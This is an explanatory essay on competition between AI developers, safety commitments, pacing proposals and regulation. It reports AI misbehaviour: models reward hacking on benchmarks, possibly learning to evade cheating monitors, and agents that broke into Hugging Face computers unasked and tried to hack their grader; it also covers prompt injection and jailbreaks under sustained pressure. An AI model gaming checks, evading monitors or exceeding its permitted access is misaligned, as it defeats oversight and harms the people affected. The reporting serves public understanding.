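A stylised game can show whether an argument is consistent and which facts it depends on. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, fear of a shared disaster can be enough to restrain rivals, and the outcome depends on the risk, the speed of safety work and how quickly firms can see each other's progress. The model cannot estimate any of these quantities for real companies. It also has only two firms, which can slow down but cannot choose to work harder on safety, whereas real developers can do both.

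The evidence from the experiments is even less direct. Neither race experiment includes a disaster that harms everyone, so neither tests Fudenberg and Koh's predictions. A direct test would include such a disaster and vary how soon players could see each other's progress. Even then, players competing for a £2 prize would have little in common with a company whose directors, staff, investors and regulators all influence its decisions, including whether to pause.

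Real developers also disagree about the risk. Suppose that in the earlier example, one firm believes the annual risk is 1 per cent and the other believes it is 5 per cent. The first will race even if it is certain the second would hold back. The second would prefer that both hold back, but if the first is racing, the second does better by racing too, because slowing down alone would bring it 6.7 instead of 9.1. Evidence that the risk is higher, or a penalty large enough to make racing unprofitable, might change the first firm's decision.

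## AI development: the record of developers and governments

An AI company can endanger people who have never used its products, but only through some kinds of failure. If its chatbot gives bad tax advice, the harm falls mostly on its customers, who can switch to a competitor. If its model helps somebody make a dangerous virus, everyone is at risk, however careful the other developers have been. The table sorts four safety measures by whether the failures they address mostly harm a company's customers or put everyone at risk.

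| Safety measure | Who suffers from one developer's lapse | Can other developers make up for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to help with biological or chemical weapons | Everyone | No, if the lax developer's model is capable enough |
| Protecting model weights from theft | Everyone, including the developer | No, because the thief keeps the copy |
| Holding back a system that might escape control | Everyone | No |
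| Making a product reliable | Mostly the developer's own customers | Yes, because customers can switch |

*Weights* are the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has a copy can run the model without its owner's safeguards.

The weakest-link rule covers only developers whose models are capable enough to be dangerous. A model that cannot help someone make a virus adds no danger of that kind, even if it has no safeguards. When one developer reaches a dangerous capability first, safety depends on that developer alone until another catches up. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If he is right, a leader's safeguards can protect everyone for a few months,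 but within about a year the outcome may depend on the least careful of several companies, since an attacker can try them all.

The companies may not be playing a minimum-effort game, however. Safeguards annoy customers when they block harmless questions, so a developer, like a DNA supplier, may need a legal duty more than reassurance that its competitors will adopt them too. Model weights are a developer's most valuable asset, so it has a reason to guard them whatever its competitors do, though perhaps not well enough to stop a state's intelligence service. Whether a developer wants to hold back a dangerous system depends on the risk and the profits at stake, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

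### How much developers differ

In December 2026 the startup Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public collection of 17 tests of AI models. One of them measures *reward hacking*, a form of cheating in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a similar test by the non-profit Center for AI Safety. The table combines CheatBench results with figures from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

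| Model | Cheating rate, Gray Swan | Cheating rate, CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | – |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 | – | 39% |
| xAI's Grok | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 78% |
| Google's Gemini | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 75% |
| DeepSeek | – | 75% |

Cheating rates differ very widely between developers on both tests, but they also depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated more than twice as often on CheatBench as on Gray Swan's tasks. OpenAI's models took the top four places in Gray Swan's ranking. On CheatBench, Muse Spark came second with 39 per cent, so any OpenAI model in that ranking cheated at least as often. The two organisations may have tested different versions, which could explain part of the difference.

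A cheating rate is also only a proxy for the failures that could harm everyone. An agent's faking a 3D rendering for a customer is weak evidence about whether it would help somebody make a virus. Gray Swan argues that the two are connected, because a model can learn in training to pass a check without doing the task, and this behaviour may carry over to settings with higher stakes. That is plausible, but a developer can do well on one measure and badly on another. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the model most resistant to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The attacks succeeded against it only 2.3 per cent of the time, but another Google model was among the worst cheaters.

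Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. This weakness matters more for a safety floor than cheating does, because an attacker who can keep trying may eventually get past even a safeguard that stops 99 per cent of attempts.

Low cheating rates can also mislead. In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan recommends aiming for a rate very close to zero, because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. At 1,000 opportunities a day, a rate of 0.8 per cent means eight dishonest actions. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses another model to check each run for cheating. This monitor can miss cases, so UK AISI treats its results as lower bounds, and the true rate may be higher. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, warns that training may inadvertently teach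 models to evade such monitors. A regulator that set a maximum cheating rate could therefore reward models that hide their cheating.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights. They cannot recall copies of these *open-weight* models or add safeguards to them later, and users can retrain the models to remove the safeguards they came with. A minimum safety standard for open-weight models therefore has to apply before release.

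In Gray Swan's tests, open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. Attackers succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent of the time. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, says a company running such a model on its own computers needs to know that it behaves reasonably by default. Better default behaviour would protect that company from outside attackers but would not stop a user who wants to remove the safeguards.

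Open-weight models are spreading quickly. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs called this a security risk and recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work. Such a restriction protects the agencies and companies that follow it from a flawed model, but not from an attacker who downloads the same model.

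If Chinese developers stay six to twelve months behind and keep publishing their weights, a dangerous capability could become freely available within a year of the first closed model that has it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, argues that no law can both let anyone publish any model and prevent catastrophic misuse. Opponents of regulation fear that officials with power over dangerous models would use it to stop all open publication. Mowshowitz's argument is sound if some open-weight models could cause a catastrophe, but it does not show which models a law should restrict.

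### Promises that depend on competitors

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to keep the risks from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who did not think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, describes a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused and the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

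Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, some of the recommendations used to be unilateral commitments. The company still promises to maintain at least its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, but it does not promise to secure its model weights against the most capable states unless others do the same.

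Two further promises to delay, and one to make an effort, depend on competitors. The promises to delay cover only *highly capable* models. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if it accompanies a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is due largely to AI itself. The company may be close to this point, since METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

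| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can show that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed those competitors' protection, and to delay until it can |
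| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors resembles the best response in a minimum-effort game, which is to match the lowest effort among the other players. But the promise applies only if all the competitors have contained the risk and Anthropic has strong evidence that each of them has done so. If one falls short, Anthropic need not match even the careful ones and must keep only its unconditional protections. Several developers with the same policy could all be willing to do more and still wait for one another. The promise could therefore help maintain a high common standard, but it does little to create one.

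*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the site Tech Trenches, dismisses Anthropic's earlier pledge to slow down if every competitor did so as one "that never has to be kept". That criticism fits the promise about careful competitors better than the one about being in the lead, which does not require competitors to do anything. But a company whose competitors are only a few months behind will seldom have clear evidence of a safe lead, so the promise about being in the lead may rarely apply. Under the promise to copy better safeguards, the company would match its most careful competitor instead of its least careful one, which could gradually raise the common standard where improvements take few resources.

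Other developers have made similar reservations. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announced the change and stayed more protective than that competitor. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's rules might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

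Withdrawing a promise can also make later coordination harder. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that people relied on Anthropic's earlier commitments and now have less reason to trust any developer's word, though he credits the company for announcing the change in advance. An unconditional promise is risky for the company that makes it, but it gives competitors more to rely on. Anthropic kept the right to pause even when none of its conditions apply, and by November it had used that right.

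### Pacing in the summer and autumn of 2026

In late July, 1,224 employees of companies that develop the most capable AI models signed an open letter to the US government. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reprints it in full. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

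The same month, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into computers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. They also tried to hack the program that was grading them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) treated the incident as a warning to every developer. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He also worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

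His essay, published in September, proposed that developers slow down enough for safety work to keep up. The plan has three parts:

- Each company gives outside evaluators permanent access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Some of this needs government help, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
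- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal, and OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators. Governments were less receptive. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese development.

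On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay *pretraining*, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company would use the time to improve security and alignment, the work of making a model behave as people intend. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it had also paused the general release of new frontier models. After training a new frontier model, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it for research into more capable ones.

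Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of its length. An estimate far below six weeks is unsurprising, because delaying one stage of one company's work leaves its other research and all its competitors free to continue. The estimate does not cover any safety improvements Anthropic makes in the meantime or any effect on other companies.

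Outsiders can do little to check the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic alone knew the original date and alone decides when the work is good enough. The company had told prospective investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and described the possible loss of ground to competitors as a risk. A false statement to investors could have had legal consequences, so the delay is probably real. It is harder to say how far it set Anthropic back. Amodei has said that an earlier decision to hold a model back from February to June probably gave up a large part of a several-month lead.

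### Does one careful developer make a difference?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that nobody knows how to make an AI safe if it is far more capable than people, so it does not matter who builds one or how careful they try to be. They call for an international agreement to stop everyone from building one. On this view, restraint follows a strict weakest-link rule, so one company's delay helps only if it leads to a wider halt.

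Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how developers build and test their systems, and that the right choices could make it very small. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore disagree with him more about the technology than about the theory of coordination. If each of five developers has a 1 per cent chance a year of accidentally causing a disaster, the total risk is 4.9 per cent a year. If one of them cuts its own risk to 0.2 per cent, the total falls to 4.1 per cent. But if the other four each had a 90 per cent chance, even perfect safety at the fifth would make almost no difference.

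The example also shows why accidents differ from misuse. An attacker can look for the most careless developer, whereas each developer's accidents add to the total independently. A careful company therefore reduces its own contribution to the total risk of accidents, even if no other company follows its example.

Amodei expects a "race to the top", in which competitors copy published safety methods and try to match practices that attract good staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become more interested. There is some evidence for such an effect. After Anthropic published its first safety policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind developed their own, and state laws in California and New York later required such frameworks. OpenAI also matched the promise on evaluators within days. But frameworks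 and evaluators burden a developer much less than delays do, so these cases don't show that competitors would copy a more burdensome precaution.

A company can also make matters worse by taking the lead. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but adds that it gives a company more influence over the others. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that this influence does not justify the acceleration, because he thinks Anthropic's own standards are still far too low. He also notes that Amodei gives no reason to believe that AI can be built safely, or that Anthropic would notice if it could not.

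Others focus more on making lapses survivable. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan recommend measures that would be worth taking even if the danger were exaggerated. They think that, with enough preparation, society might manage the risks of automated AI research while capabilities advance faster and spread more widely than today. Noah Smith, who published their essay, mentions better security around biological laboratories as one use for extra time. Such layered defences protect well against a lone attacker who still needs equipment and materials, but less well against the disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares expect, because an AI far more capable than people might get past every layer.

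Critics of a common floor worry that it would protect incumbents. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thinks the company's leaders are sincere. But a rule can protect an incumbent whatever its supporters intend. If compliance cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.04 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 20 per cent for one that earns $100 million.

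Exempting small developers reduces this problem but leaves a gap if one of them builds a dangerous model or publishes its weights. A threshold based on capability would fit the weakest-link rule better than one based on revenue, provided regulators can measure capability before release. Anthropic's self-interest leads Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, to a different conclusion. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry, and especially its leading company, regulate itself.

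### Attempts at a common floor

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the agreement as voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check its internal controls, bring in an outside auditor and give a committee of independent directors responsibility for the results. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*).

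The accord gives developers common procedures but no common level of safety. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement does not name a shared auditor or a single testing method. A company with weak controls could therefore hire an undemanding auditor and still comply. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could eventually fill this gap. Until then, they are in a similar position to the subjects in Vienna who did not know the threshold and so had no obvious number to agree on.

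Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in the summer of 2026. The bill would require developers to publish safety frameworks and to report incidents and risks from models they use internally. It would also let the government shut systems down in an emergency. Mowshowitz criticizes the bill because it would not require developers to bring catastrophic risk below any particular level and would permanently override state rules. If the one federal official in charge did not enforce the law, nobody else could.

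In his second essay, Amodei proposed a stricter law. It would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and block the training or release of models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities. Every frontier developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. States could usually set stricter rules, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Such a law would make American competitors share the burden of waiting, which a voluntary delay cannot do.

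The European Union's AI Act already covers companies that put the most capable general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. They must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. As with DNA screening, access to a large market gives foreign companies a reason to comply. But the duties apply to models on the market, so they offer less protection against a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

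In November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the country would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The G20 includes the United States and China, so such an agreement could cover developers that American and European rules do not.

### How anyone would check

A rule changes a developer's incentives only if breaking it is likely to have consequences. The EU can fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. If regulators had a 25 per cent chance of discovering a violation, the expected fine would be at most $375 million. The company could still profit from a hidden lapse if it expected to gain more than that.

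Embedded evaluators could make discovery more likely. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he expects them to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. But according to Mowshowitz, developers have given evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. There are also few trusted evaluators, and ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* refers to METR's "monopoly on trust". If one organisation examined every developer, a flaw in its methods could affect them all, just as a flaw in software that every DNA supplier uses could affect every supplier.

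Evaluators also need something to measure. Nathan Lambert, a guest on *ModelTalk*, argues that nobody can measure the frontier of AI, although he prefers pacing to a pause. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI has suggested using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. This would give companies a common number, but pretraining is only the first stage, and a model can gain dangerous abilities later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to have its own policy on the pace of development by that date.

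Checking is harder still between countries that do not trust each other. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model, built by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between two players. Depending on the payoffs, both players pause, both race, both want to pause but each fears the other will not, or the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. Only the case of mutual fear resembles a minimum-effort game. If the follower is sprinting, reassurance from the leader would not help, because the follower stops only if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe. Restricting its supply of chips does not increase that fear.

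The same article compares a limit on AI's self-improvement with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests, which other countries could not reliably detect. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. The AI Futures Project nevertheless proposes that the United States and China pause frontier research for a couple of years, with elaborate measures against cheating. In *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, Albergotti finds the plan's hopes for political leadership unrealistic. So far the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would not require either country to reveal how fast its AI is advancing.
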